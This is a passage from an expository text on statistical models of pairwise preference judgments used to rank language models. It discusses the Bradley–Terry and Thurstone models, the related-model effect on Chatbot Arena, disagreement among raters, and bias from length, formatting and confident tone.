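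Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, identified one source of the misfit. They analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and compared pairs of related models with unrelated pairs. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect with a multiplier k:

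log-odds of i winning = k × (score(i) − score(j)).

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated pairs. The estimate was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%.

Thurstone's full law may explain this. Two versions of a model tend to produce similar answers, so a worker who likes one answer will probably like the other, and the two impressions are positively correlated. This correlation makes σ(i,j) smaller, so the same difference in scores produces a more lopsided win rate. If impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 1 − 1/1.37² = 0.47 between versions. Bakshi and colleagues' finding conflicts with Xing's earlier suggestion that workers pay too little attention to differences that are hard to see,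 which would make near-copies look closer than they are.

The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Related versions tie in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The multipliers above leave ties out, and counting each tie as half a win reduces them to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried models that allow for cycles, but these predicted new votes hardly any better than a single score did. This suggests that cycles matter little on Chatbot Arena and that the main problem is the scale stretching for some pairs. Correcting for the stretching barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The stretching matters more to a company that wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, which the company can measure better by comparing the two directly.

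### When workers disagree

Suppose half of the workers like short answers and prefer system X to system Y by a distance of 1, while the other half like long answers and prefer Y by the same distance. X wins 84% of the judgments in the first group and 16% in the second. Together that makes 50%, so the estimated distance is zero. Anyone reading the scores would think that people found X and Y about equally good, which is true of neither group. With other mixtures, the score mostly reflects who happened to take part:

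| Workers who like short answers | Win rate of X | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.54 |
| 100% | 84% | 1.00 |

In the evenly divided case, two workers chosen at random agree 50% of the time, the same as if everyone were tossing coins. But a worker who judges a similar pair again makes the same choice 73% of the time. Repeating some comparisons with the same worker can therefore distinguish opposing tastes from carelessness.

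*Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) reports that translation judges agreed with themselves more than with each other. Kappa was 0.455 between a judge's first and second answers to the same question, and 0.284 between different judges. Self-agreement was higher in seven of the eight language pairs. Lasting differences in taste could explain this, but so could judges remembering their first answers, or differences in how well they knew the languages.

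#### Separate scores and worker terms

The simplest remedy is to fit separate scores for each group of workers or for each criterion. In the example of K, L and M, separate scales would put K first for accuracy, L for style and M for brevity, and readers could decide which criterion matters most to them. However, separate scores are less precise. If researchers split the judgments into two equal groups, each group's standard errors are about 1.41 times as large as with all the judgments together.

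Researchers can also keep all the judgments in one model and let the scores depend on the worker. In the general form that Cattelan describes, system i's score for worker s is

μ(i) + β × x(s,i) + u(s,i).

Here x(s,i) describes a known link between the worker and the system, β is the strength of its effect, and u(s,i) is the worker's remaining personal taste, modeled as a random draw. A trait that raises every score equally, as a worker's age might, cancels out, so it cannot enter the model.

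Cattelan illustrates the method with 303 students in Vienna who compared six foreign universities. With one score per university, the model gives London a 61% chance of being preferred to Paris and Paris a 28% chance, with no preference in the rest. When the model also includes the students' languages and main subjects, these chances vary between students. For a student who knows English and French, they are 46% for London and 41% for Paris if the student specialises in management, and 55% and 33% if the student specialises in a different subject.

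The log-linear form of the Bradley–Terry model makes it easy to test for such differences with standard software. It predicts the counts themselves. Within a group of workers, the expected number of times they prefer i to j is

log(expected count) = pair constant + λ(i) − λ(j),

where λ is half the system's score on the log-odds scale. Researchers fit the model once with the same λ for everyone and once with a separate λ for each group, then compare the likelihoods. Suppose 100 judgments from each of the two groups above split 84–16 and 16–84. Separate scores raise the log-likelihood from −138.6 to −87.9. Twice the difference is 101, and a value above 3.84 would already be significant at the 5% level.

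These methods require knowing which group each worker belongs to. When the relevant trait is unknown, a program can look for hidden groups. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that each choice comes from one of several consistent orders and estimates those orders from the choices. It applies the method to preferences that language models express, where mixing the orders can produce cycles. The same idea suits human workers, but only if each makes enough judgments, because one judgment per worker is not enough to distinguish personal taste from noise.

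Other models do not use a single scale. Cattelan describes a version of Bradley–Terry that places each competitor on a plane, which can represent cycles but does not yield a final ranking. Maydeu-Olivares allows correlated impressions and adds a separate random error for every pair. Setting some of these errors to zero restricts cycles to particular combinations of competitors, so researchers can check whether the inconsistency comes from a few of them.

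### Length, formatting and a confident tone

Workers can also agree for bad reasons. They have limited time, and they can see that an answer is long, neatly laid out or confident more easily than they can check whether it is true. The preference for longer summaries in OpenAI's 2020 study was one example.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. First, one group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source lowered them much less, so a text could contain such errors and still score well.

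They then gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and had workers judge 1,500 of the resulting texts. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' checks found fewer.

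Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this alone doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident. The researchers got better evidence by using instructions to control the tone. Texts written to sound authoritative got slightly higher quality ratings, and cautious ones got the lowest. The cautious texts partly deserved their low ratings, since the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, but the results on factual errors exclude refusals.

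The workers saw two texts at a time but gave ratings instead of choosing between them. Asking them to choose would probably not remove the bias, because it does not make the facts any easier to check. Asking separately about accuracy may not help much either. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer to the wrong question, the workers marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, even though they had instructions to judge facts independently of the question.

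### Correcting for style

Arena's style control adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, as the previous section described. The correction works because a system's answers are not always longer than its opponent's. Suppose X's answer is longer than Y's in 80% of their comparisons. X wins 60% of those, and 40% of the comparisons in which its answer is shorter. Its overall win rate is

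0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

The longer answer wins 60% of the time whichever system wrote it. The fit therefore attributes X's whole lead to length and gives the two systems equal scores. If X's answers were longer in every comparison, the effects of length and content could not be separated using these votes alone, and the estimate would depend on comparisons between other systems.

The correction can change systems' positions considerably. The small models that fell in Arena's first trial apparently owed a good deal of their uncorrected scores to presentation.

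It is debatable whether the systems deserved credit for the format and length of their answers. Xing treats a preference for familiar formats or concise answers as a distortion of the judgment a person would reach after careful thought. But a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and someone in a hurry has good reason to prefer a short answer. An answer can also be longer because it contains more information, such as three side effects of a drug instead of two. A regression can't separate useful length from padding, so it estimates the average effect of length on votes and removes that amount from both.

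A correction is most justified when a feature misleads people about something they care about, as a confident tone does about facts. Arena's correction covers length and formatting but not tone, which is harder to measure. The correction also assumes that style affects all voters equally. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, the estimated effect of length is close to zero, so the correction changes almost nothing.

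Publishing both scores is a sensible compromise. The plain score predicts which system people will choose given how the systems actually write, while the corrected score predicts which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting. To find out whether people have good reason to prefer a stylistic feature, researchers could have some workers check the facts, or use the answers for a task, before they choose. If the preference disappears, workers were probably using the feature as a shortcut for judging quality.
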